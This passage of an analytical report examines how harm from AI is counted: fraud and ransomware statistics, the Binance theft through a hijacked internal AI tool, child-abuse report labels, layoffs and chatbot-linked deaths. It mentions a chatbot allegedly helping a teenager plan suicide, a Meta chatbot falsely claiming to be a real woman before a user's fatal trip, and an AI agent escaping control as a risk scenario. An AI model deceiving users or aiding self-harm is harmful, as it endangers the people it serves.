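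The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates death and illness worldwide, uses both methods and keeps the results in separate tables. Its table of causes includes each death once, for example under lung cancer or road injuries. Its table of risk factors covers the same deaths again. For each risk, the researchers compare actual exposure with the level that would do the least harm, which for smoking means that nobody smokes. The study attributed 10.8 million deaths in 2019 to high blood pressure and 8.7 million to tobacco. A smoker with high blood pressure who died of a heart attack can count towards both, so adding the two figures to get 19.5 million would count some deaths twice.

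Alcohol appears in both the table of causes and the table of risk factors. A death from alcohol dependence goes under alcohol use disorders in the table of causes. If a drunk driver dies in a crash, the death goes under road injuries, and alcohol's part appears only among the risk factors. AI could also appear in both tables, with a self-driving car's failure to brake among the causes and AI's contribution to fraud among the risk factors.

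Some risk factors work through others. Obesity, for instance, raises blood pressure, which causes strokes. The study's researchers include this *mediated* effect in obesity's own total, because reducing obesity would prevent those strokes too. When they combine the two risks, they remove the part of obesity's effect that passes through blood pressure to avoid counting it twice. As a simplified example, suppose obesity accounts for 40 percent of strokes, high blood pressure accounts for 30 percent, and half of obesity's effect passes through blood pressure. The researchers would cut obesity's share to 20 percent before combining the two, and the joint fraction would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent instead of 58. A study of cybercrime would need the same correction if it listed both AI and stolen passwords as risk factors, since criminals use AI to steal passwords.

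Death certificates record some of the detail that a single category leaves out. A doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to the death and, separately, other conditions that contributed. Statisticians then use international rules to choose one *underlying cause*, roughly the disease, injury or event that started the chain. The US National Center for Health Statistics also keeps the rest, up to 20 conditions for each death.

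On a death certificate for an overdose, the poisoning is the underlying cause and the drugs are listed as contributing causes. In 2022 the United States had 107,941 overdose deaths. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were involved in 73,838 of them, stimulants such as methamphetamine in 34,022, and cocaine in 27,569. These three counts alone add up to 135,429, which is 27,488 more than the number of deaths, because someone who took both fentanyl and cocaine is counted under each. The counts follow an involvement rule, so they don't establish which drug made the difference, which the medical experts in *Burrage* could not say either.

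Fraud statisticians could copy this arrangement. They would record the call to the grandmother once, as fraud, and list the cloned voice as a contributing factor. National totals would come only from the offence column, and readers would know that the contributing-factor rows overlap. This seems to be the best available format for AI, because nobody would have to choose between classifying the harm as fraud and classifying it as AI. It would still work only if somebody found out that the voice was cloned.

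### A rule for dividing the loss

Sometimes people need shares that add up to the total, for instance to divide a bill. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, and it works equally well for a loss. A cause's *Shapley value* is the amount it adds to the loss when the causes are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

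A fraud of 100,000 that would not have happened without AI has two causes, the criminal and AI, which can be counted in either order. If the criminal comes first, there is no loss until AI is added, so AI adds 100,000. If AI comes first, it adds nothing, because it causes no loss without the criminal. The average across the two orders is 50,000, so AI's share of the 60 frauds of this kind is 3 million.

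In each fraud that AI made twice as large, the criminal alone would have taken 50,000. AI adds the other 50,000 when it is counted second and nothing when it is counted first, so its average share is 25,000, or 1.5 million over 60 frauds. It adds nothing in either order to the 180 frauds that would have gone the same way without it. This brings AI's total share to 4.5 million, half of the 9 million in excess harm. The other 95.5 million of the country's fraud losses is attributed to the criminals.

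Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. A cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. Two causes that always make the same difference get the same share. And a cause's share of the harm from fraud plus its share of the harm from cyberattacks equals its share of the two harms combined.

Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed the same averaging in *Sequential and Average Attributable Fractions as Aids in the Selection of Preventive Strategies* (1995), and epidemiologists have used it since. In the example with 40 and 30 percent, AI accounts for 40 percent if researchers remove it first and 28 percent if they remove it after the weak checks, for an average of 34. Weak checks account for 30 percent if removed first and 18 percent if removed second, for an average of 24. The averages add up to 58 percent, which is the joint fraction.

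However, AI's share depends on which causes are counted. If careful banks would have stopped all 300 payments in the frauds that involved AI, the banks' carelessness is a third cause, and the three causes can be added in six orders. AI adds its 9 million only in the two orders in which it comes last, so its share falls from 4.5 million to 3 million, even though AI did the same thing as before. The criminals and the banks equally split the remaining 27 million lost in those frauds.

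| Causes in the calculation | AI's share, in millions |
|---|---|
| Criminals and AI | 4.5 |
| Criminals, AI and careless banks | 3 |
| Criminals, a voice cloner and a chatbot, if AI makes a difference only when they have both | 6 |
| Criminals and five interchangeable voice cloners | 1.5 |

Splitting AI into two tools that criminals need together raises its share to 6 million, because each tool gets a third of the 9 million. Splitting it instead into the five competing voice cloners lowers its share to 1.5 million. A cloner adds to the loss only if the criminals come first and that cloner comes second, which happens in one order out of 30, so each company's share is 300,000. That is more sensible than assigning each company zero or 9 million. But if another rival entered the market, AI's total share would fall even if fraudsters stole the same amount.

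### Whether to apportion at all

Apportionment is useful for deciding how much each party should pay. If a government wanted AI companies, banks and telephone companies to pay into a fund for fraud victims, charging each for all the harm it could have prevented would collect payment for the same loss several times. Courts in many countries already divide damages among defendants. The Shapley value at least applies one method to everyone, and its four conditions are easy to defend.

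The main argument against this method is that its shares may not describe anything real. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two people lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no measurement will show how much of the wall each one built. The same is true of a fraud that needs both a criminal and a cloned voice. The even split comes from averaging over hypothetical orderings of the causes, and no experiment could show it to be wrong.

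Apportioned shares also mislead people who want to prevent harm. In the invented country, getting rid of criminals' AI would save 9 million, not its apportioned share of 4.5 million. A minister who compared that share with the cost of a new restriction might reject one worth having. The shares don't measure blame either. The calculation above gives the careless banks the same share as the criminals, which few people would accept as a moral judgement.

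The calculation is also hard to do in practice, because it needs an estimate of the loss for every combination of causes, and ten causes have 1,024 combinations. Investigators can rarely establish what would have happened without even one of the causes. It seems best to use apportionment only for dividing costs, and to use the excess harm from each cause to decide what to prevent.

### The Binance theft

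On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) relays the company's account of the attack. In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the device and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, another engineer looking for a new job interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later, they used one of those machines to start emptying the wallets.

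This theft could be counted on several lists. It could go under North Korean hacking, since the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, though North Korea denies it. A police force that tracks fake recruiters could file it under sham recruitment. It could also go under cryptocurrency security, since TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* points to the systems that authorise payments from Binance's wallets. The AI Incident Database's *Cryptocurrency wallets* page includes it as Incident 1817 because of the hijacked tool.

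Each choice is reasonable, but the totals of these lists should not be added together. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* gives $7.4 billion for 2026, and by the firm's figures the Binance theft makes up about 86 percent of that. A total for AI-related theft would probably include the same $6.3 billion. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026) reports an estimate that suspected North Korean attacks caused nearly 89 percent of cryptocurrency hacking losses in the year to 29 October. It notes that the reports do not specify whether this includes the Binance theft. Either way, AI's share could exceed the remaining 11 percent, because North Korean hackers can use AI.

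Finding duplicates takes care. The AI Incident Database gives the amount stolen as $6.34 billion, TRM Labs as $6.36 billion and Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) as $6.4 billion, so a program that matched records by amount could count one theft as three. The database has a single record of the theft, with four news reports, but it lists the party that used the AI under six overlapping labels, including "hackers", "cybercriminals" and "Government of North Korea". A researcher who added up incidents by these labels would count the theft six times. Counting reports instead would make other comparisons misleading, because the database's record of North Korean workers who use false identities to get jobs abroad covers a whole campaign and has 41 reports (AI Incident Database, *Government of North Korea*).

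The size of the loss also depends on whose loss is counted. Binance and others froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and Binance says it is repaying every affected customer. Adding its repayments to the customers' stolen funds would count the same money twice.

### What AI changed

Some people treated the theft as an AI attack from the start. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one such warning four days before Binance published its account. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quoted Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI is making hacking much easier. In the quoted remarks, he was talking about hacking in general and did not identify anything the attackers had done with AI.

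Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, thinks this misses what was new, which he says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* was Binance's own AI, not any AI the hackers had. Apart from the hijacked tool, he argues, the attackers relied on familiar methods: poisoned software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. None of these required an AI model. Segal calls the hack the first large incident in the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

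His list is a persuasive account of what the attackers needed, but it doesn't show that they used no AI of their own. They could have used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages even if they didn't need one. The claim to be first also depends on the word "large". Six months earlier, hackers had reached the internal systems of Vercel, a web infrastructure company, through a compromised AI tool from another firm, according to the OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026). That breach exposed credentials, but the entry mentions no theft on this scale.

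A final-channel rule counts none of the $6.3 billion Binance theft as harm from AI, while the involvement rule counts all of it. Under the but-for test, the excess harm from AI could be zero if the hackers had another way to reach the two wallet developers' machines, or the full amount if they needed the AI tool. Binance has not disclosed how they exploited the tool.

Dividing the harm among its causes does not settle this either. Suppose the hackers, the sham interview, the weak protection of the wallets and the AI tool were all necessary for the theft. The Shapley value then gives each a quarter of the loss, or about $1.6 billion. Segal also says that running outside code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted after use, would have prevented the entire attack. If he is right, the engineer's use of a work computer was a fifth necessary cause, and AI's share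 falls to about $1.3 billion. If the hackers could have succeeded without the AI tool, its share is zero however many other causes are counted.

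## What published totals of AI-enabled harm actually count

Organisations that publish yearly totals of AI-enabled harm count cases that somebody has labelled as involving AI, because nobody can study thousands of frauds or layoffs as closely as investigators studied the Binance theft. The label may come from a victim who mentioned AI, a company that ticked a box or an employer explaining why it cut jobs. The meaning of the total therefore depends largely on who labelled the cases and what they knew.

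### Fraud reported to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the bureau's first to include a figure for AI-related losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports from the public, received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 percent of about a million complaints and 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

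Under the counting rule, which is in an appendix, a complaint is AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can add descriptions, but they mostly have only the victim's account to rely on. The count could therefore include an investment scam that promised returns from an AI trading program, even if the program never existed and the fraudster used no AI. It would leave out a complaint from a grandmother who never suspected that the voice on the phone was a clone.

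Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71 percent. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress, probably the best-known kind of AI fraud, account for a little over $5 million. The FBI reports that investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. This may be true, but the gap between the two investment scam figures is not evidence for it, because most of these scams would also not be labelled as AI-related if most of the fraudsters had used no AI.

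The label can overlap with others. About $659 million of the AI-related losses also count as cryptocurrency losses, so adding the FBI's totals for AI and cryptocurrency would count that money twice. The breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, so readers cannot assign the other 8,868 to any listed offence. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend yet. Any future trend will partly reflect how readily people think of AI when they describe a crime.

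The $893 million figure is far below the best-known forecast. In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte projected that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. This projection appears to cover fraud in general, not just fraud that uses AI, and to treat AI as a reason for its growth. Its starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that people reported to IC3 in 2023 for all crimes, with or without AI.

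Reported losses have roughly followed Deloitte's forecast. Growth of 32 percent a year would have brought them to about $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI's total was $20.9 billion. This does not show that AI drove the increase, because losses grew faster before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Losses reported to IC3 rose about 57 percent a year between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and 27 percent a year between 2022 and 2025.

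For its forecast, Deloitte scored each of the 26 kinds of fraud in IC3's data for exposure to generative AI. It then assumed growth rates for conservative, base and aggressive adoption, based on past trends and the judgement of its own fraud specialists. All three scenarios include generative AI, so the differences between them don't measure the excess harm that AI causes. In the aggressive scenario, AI email fraud alone would cost about $11.5 billion by 2027. In 2025, victims reported losing $3.0 billion to all fraud involving compromised business email, and only $30 million of that, from 135 complaints, had the FBI's AI label.

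Both figures also leave out most unreported scams. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults for *United States of Scams* (2026) and estimated that scams cost individuals about $68 billion in 2025. Only 13 percent of victims told the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Applying the FBI's 4.3 percent to $68 billion would give $2.9 billion of AI-related losses, but this assumes that unreported scams involve AI as often as reported ones and that their victims notice it as often. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, while the average loss reported to the FBI was $20,699, so the two groups of victims are probably quite different.

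The FBI's total shows only that more than 22,000 cybercrime complaints mentioned AI in 2025. The actual number of frauds involving AI could be higher, because many victims would not have known that AI was used. In principle it could also be lower, because some victims may have mentioned AI when none was used.

### The 80 percent ransomware figure

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, made a far larger claim about AI's role than anything in the FBI's data. Its subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of the authors were from the MIT Sloan School of Management, and others worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity software.

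*When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of about 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024, or more than 2,272, to criminal groups that used AI. Attributing an attack to such a group does not establish that AI was used in that attack. If a group once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, counting by group would include all its attacks, even those in which AI had no part. This rule is broader even than the involvement rule.

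The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) stated that AI now "powered" 80 percent of ransomware attacks. By September, Sivesind was describing autonomous AI agents that run whole campaigns, from scouting the target to extortion, and saying the statistic was based on comprehensive real-world data. Neither explained how anyone had determined that a particular attack involved AI.

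Security researchers raised that question in the autumn. Techzine reports that critics could not tell how the authors had identified AI's involvement, and that the paper cited malware projects that had been inactive for years. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that two well-known researchers also criticized the paper, with Kevin Beaumont calling the findings almost complete nonsense and Marcus Hutchins mocking the methods. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

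In remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont said that companies that respond to attacks keep finding the same ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. This is good evidence that attackers seldom need AI to get in, but weaker evidence about whether they use it afterwards, for instance to sort stolen files or negotiate a ransom. His conclusion that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" was too strong, because Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that a criminal with little technical skill was using its Claude model to develop and sell ransomware.

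Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025, 16 had the AI label, or 0.4 percent, with no reported losses. That figure relies on victims, who could rarely know whether AI was involved. A hospital employee who finds the files locked, for example, can't see whether a chatbot helped write the program. The withdrawn paper's 80 percent came from a label applied to criminal groups without adequate evidence, so it would be a mistake to assume that the true share lies somewhere between the two figures.

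### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that makes the reports available to police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 AI-linked reports for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a total of more than 1.5 million for 2025, more than twenty times the 2024 figure.

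The AI label on reports to NCMEC came mostly from a "Generative AI" checkbox on its reporting form, which the company filing the report decides whether to tick. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies use the box for different things. One may have found an AI-generated image, another may have blocked a user who typed an abusive request, and a third may have found old photographs in training data. Unless the company adds a note, these reports look the same.

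The misunderstanding started in July 2025, when The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper added a correction a day later saying that the number also included attempts to generate material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports, because Amazon had filed 380,000 of them and later said that none involved AI-generated material.

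Amazon had been scanning public web data for matches with known abuse images before using the data to train its AI models. Bloomberg's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) revealed this in January, six months after the first headlines. In the meantime, Pfefferkorn notes, the press release for a US Senate bill on AI training data had cited the newspaper article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

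Nearly all of Amazon's reports turned out not to involve even known abuse images. The company had set its scanner to accept loose matches to miss as little as possible. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) disclosed that people had since checked the 1,098,047 items it reported in 2025 and that 99.6 percent were false positives. Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports, leaving 4,376 confirmed ones.

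Those 4,376 items show real abuse, but the abuse happened before any AI was involved. The items are connected to AI only because a company found them in web data it wanted to use to train a model, and removed them. A safety measure therefore produced most of the apparent increase in AI harm. The equivalent in the invented country would be banks using AI to screen payments and statisticians counting every alarm, including the false ones, as an AI fraud.

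NCMEC published a breakdown of the 2025 reports, which shows how much the total depends on the definition.

| What the AI-linked report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Users uploading files and writing prompts to try to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
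| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | More than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | More than 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* adds three of these rows together to get 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI material. This seems the most useful figure for anyone concerned with criminal use of AI. It is less than 1 percent of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC received in 2025, while the headline figure of 1.5 million is 7 percent. The narrowest row has 7,000 reports, about 0.5 percent of the headline figure.

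NCMEC's AI page now gives a total of more than 400,000 AI-linked reports for 2025, apparently because it leaves out Amazon's reports. It also puts more than 200,000 reports in the "too little information" row. On the new total, AI-linked reports rose about sixfold from 67,000 in 2024. That increase is uncertain because Pfefferkorn found that Amazon's AI division had already filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If those came from the same kind of scan and are part of the 67,000, removing the mistaken reports from both years gives a rise of about elevenfold.

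Counts of images don't depend on the checkbox because trained staff look at each file. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and gets it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 14 percent. AI-linked reports to NCMEC rose at least sixfold in the same year.

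The IWF's analysts can assess only what they find or receive, so the 14 percent rise in images may only reflect more searching. But each item in the IWF's total is a file that a specialist judged to be AI-generated abuse, which makes the total much better evidence about AI-generated images than a ticked box. Growth may also have sped up since, as the IWF said in October 2026 that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

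A third kind of count relies on children's own judgment of whether an image is fake. A British service called Report Remove helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software. The child usually knows that no such photograph was ever taken, but has no special knowledge of how the image was made.

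NCMEC has told Pfefferkorn that it is modernising its reporting system to allow more detail, which will take several years. It added that better forms only help if companies fill them in. Amazon's reports included neither the file nor any information about where it came from, and NCMEC learned about the false positives only about a week before the news article appeared. Separate boxes for training data, prompts and generated images would still have prevented most of the confusion, since Amazon knew all along which one applied.

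### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of job cuts announced by American employers. Since 2023, it has tracked AI as one of the reasons for cuts. For 2025, the latest full year, the firm attributed 54,836 of 1,206,374 cuts, or 4.5 percent, to AI. More than half of the cuts attributed to AI (31,039) came in October.

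Challenger counts a whole job cut as AI-related if the employer gives AI as a reason, as under the involvement rule. Its overall total of job cuts includes only those that employers announce. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 20 million people a year, mostly without any announcement, so the cuts that Challenger attributes to AI amount to about 0.3 percent of all layoffs and discharges.

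Critics accuse employers of overstating AI's part in layoffs, which they call "AI washing". Investors may welcome news that a company is becoming more efficient, but worry if it admits to weak sales or to having hired too many people during the pandemic. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suggested in January 2026 that some companies were presenting layoffs as good news by attributing them to AI. A company's explanation can also change. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it wrote to staff about how AI was transforming business. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, but by the company's culture.

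Employers also have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI. A company that tells its staff AI has replaced their colleagues can expect anger from those who remain and questions from unions and politicians. In March 2025, New York State added a checkbox to its mandatory layoff notices for employers to indicate whether technology or automation was a reason. By early 2026, reportedly no company had ticked it. The same employers may mention AI to investors but leave it off an official form. Challenger may also count some AI-related cuts under other headings on its list, such as "technological update" and "restructuring".

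The count also misses any effect on hiring. If AI lets a company handle more customers without recruiting anyone, there is no layoff to announce, but a young person who would otherwise have been hired is worse off and cannot know it.

Economists try to measure these effects by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it cannot. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the records of a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The comparison accounted for company-wide events, such as a fall in sales. Most of the change came through employment rather than pay.

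This resembles an excess-harm estimate that uses less exposed workers to represent the world without AI. Its accuracy depends on how well they do so. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit technology jobs especially hard, and those jobs are also among the most exposed to AI, so some of the difference may have other causes. We also cannot convert the 13 percent into a number of people out of work, because some of the young people may have found jobs in other occupations.

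Other studies found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent up to the end of 2024. Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had after computers or the internet arrived. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but they found some signs that hiring of young people into those jobs had slowed.

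These results can be reconciled. A drop in hiring for people in their early twenties would hardly move an average over all workers, and it need not raise unemployment if they take other jobs or stay in education. The results also describe the effects of earlier and weaker AI systems than those in use at the end of 2026. If slower hiring is the main effect so far, Challenger's count of layoffs misses it. The count is a reasonable record of what employers say about layoffs, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of jobs lost to AI.

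### Deaths linked to chatbots

Lists of deaths linked to chatbots usually start from news reports and lawsuits. Wikipedia's list includes deaths for which somebody has cited conversations with a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor. That person is typically a relative who found the conversations afterwards.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI answered in court that he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides relied on his conversations with ChatGPT. The transcripts may be enough to show that the chatbot's behaviour was unacceptable, but they cannot show what he would have done without it.

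In a few cases the causal chain is clearer. Reuters reported in August 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had cognitive difficulties after a stroke. One of Meta's chatbots had told him that it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. He would almost certainly not have made the journey without the chatbot, so his death passes a but-for test. Mortality statistics classify deaths by underlying cause, so they would still count his as a fall.

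In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. This figure is an estimate of how many users had conversations that OpenAI's own automated system classified this way, though it is sometimes mistaken for a measure of deaths. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total because many of the same people will appear in several weeks.

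Most people who think about suicide do not die by it, so this number is not a count of deaths. It also does not show that ChatGPT caused these people's suicidal thoughts. In US government surveys, about 5 percent of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so many people in crisis will write to a service with 800 million users even if it has no effect on them. Some may have decided to seek help because of what the chatbot wrote, so its net effect could in principle be beneficial.

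The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, roughly 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year if using it had no effect on their risk. Many would have used it shortly before they died, as they would have used a search engine or a phone. As more people use chatbots, families will find more conversations from shortly before a death, so lists of deaths linked to chatbots can grow even if chatbots are becoming safer.

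To estimate excess deaths, researchers would need a comparison group of people who were equally at risk but did not use the chatbot. Comparing all users with all non-users would not be enough, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Researchers could make a better comparison if a company gave a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first, because they could then compare outcomes in the two halves.

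Such a study would have to be very large because suicide is rare. Suppose the true rate is 9 per 100,000 in one group and 9.9 in the other, a difference of 10 percent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. AI companies have that many users, but they generally don't know who has died, and it would be hard to justify withholding a promising safeguard for a year. Researchers would probably have to study more common outcomes, such as emergency treatment for self-harm, even though these are only a guide to the number of deaths.

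The existing lists support claims about particular products, but not an overall total. If several transcripts show a chatbot encouraging someone to hide suicidal plans, its developer has a fault to fix, regardless of how many deaths the fault has caused.

### AI that nobody notices

Most of the errors so far make AI's part look larger, but others hide it. Victims often can't tell whether AI was used, because the better it works, the fewer signs it leaves. A grandmother may become suspicious if a clone of her grandson's voice is clumsy, but a perfect clone would give her no audible clue. Specialists are also losing some of the signs they relied on. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes how analysts used to recognise generated images partly by their overly polished look, which stopped being a reliable sign in 2025.

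NCMEC's data give a rare measure of how many AI-generated files go unlabeled. Companies have been able to flag individual files as AI-generated since October 2023. Between January 2023 and December 2025 they flagged just over 11,000, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 among the files they received. Even if every flag was correct, the companies caught at most about 7 percent of what the staff found, and the staff presumably missed some too. The reporting system produced both a large overcount and a large undercount in the same year, because companies ticked the AI box on hundreds of thousands of reports with no AI-generated images in them and didn't flag most of the images that were AI-generated.

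Many forms have no place to record AI's involvement. The FBI had no AI label for complaints until 2025, so a 2024 fraud that used a cloned voice would not be labeled as AI-related in its records. A standard death certificate has no field for a chatbot, although a doctor or coroner could mention one in the description of what happened. Even when a form has a field for AI, it is of little use if nobody asks about it. A police officer taking a fraud report needs to know where the money went, and may have no reason to find out how the criminal wrote the email. The incident responders whom Beaumont cited look for how the attacker got into the network, because they have to close that entry point.

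The invented country shows how these errors combine. Fraudsters used AI in 300 of its 1,000 recorded frauds. Suppose the police now count a fraud as AI-related whenever the victim mentions AI. If victims mention it in 20 percent of the frauds that involved AI, and in 2 percent of those that did not, the police will count:

0.20 × 300 + 0.02 × 700 = 60 + 14 = 74

The official total is about a quarter of the true figure, and 14 of its 74 cases are wrongly counted. If a television campaign about voice cloning raised the share of victims who recognise AI from 20 to 40 percent, the count would rise by 81 percent, to 134, even if the crimes stayed the same.

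False labels matter most when AI use is rare. If fraudsters had used AI in only 10 of the 1,000 frauds, victims would correctly mention it in 2 and wrongly in about 20, so roughly nine in ten AI labels would be wrong. The same could be true of categories such as the FBI's 16 AI-related ransomware complaints, where a few misunderstandings would be enough to account for the whole total.

If the police know both error rates, they can work backwards from the published total. They subtract the mentions they would expect if no fraud involved AI, which is 2 percent of 1,000, and divide by the difference between the two rates:

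(74 − 20)/(0.20 − 0.02) = 300

To estimate the rates, investigators could take a random sample of labelled and unlabelled complaints and check each one for AI use, using recordings, messages and seized devices. The result would still be a count of frauds in which somebody used AI, not a measure of excess harm. Investigators would also need a third category for cases where they cannot tell whether AI was used, since most people do not record their phone calls and a call may leave nothing to examine.

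## Whether risk registers list AI separately or as a driver of other risks

Complaint totals and layoff counts cover harm that has already happened. Governments, banks and insurers also keep lists of harm that might happen, and they have to decide how to list AI before there is much harm to count. They can give AI its own entry or treat it as a *driver*, which makes other risks on the list more likely or more severe. Driver is another word for risk factor, and is the term bank supervisors mostly use.

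### What an entry needs

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Each entry has a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. Each entry also has scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains these scales. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, within two years for deliberate acts and within five years for other events. A score of 1 means less than 0.2 percent, a 4 means 5 to 25 percent, and a 5 means more than 25 percent. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy.

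Every entry also has an owner, a lead government department that scores the risk and makes sure someone has planned the response and recovery (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). For a national power failure, which the register rates as unlikely but catastrophic, the plan might include backup generators at hospitals.

An official who tried to write such an entry for AI would have trouble choosing the worst case. It could be an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack on a water company, a wave of fraud or an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. These scenarios differ in likelihood and in whom they harm, and different departments would deal with them. Choosing one would leave out the others, and an average of their scores would not accurately describe any of them.

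Even an ordinary hazard can be too varied for a single scenario. After Covid-19, the British government widened its worst-case pandemic scenario, which had been based on influenza, to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. That worked because most pandemics have similar effects, such as full hospitals and absent staff, but the scenarios for AI have much less in common.

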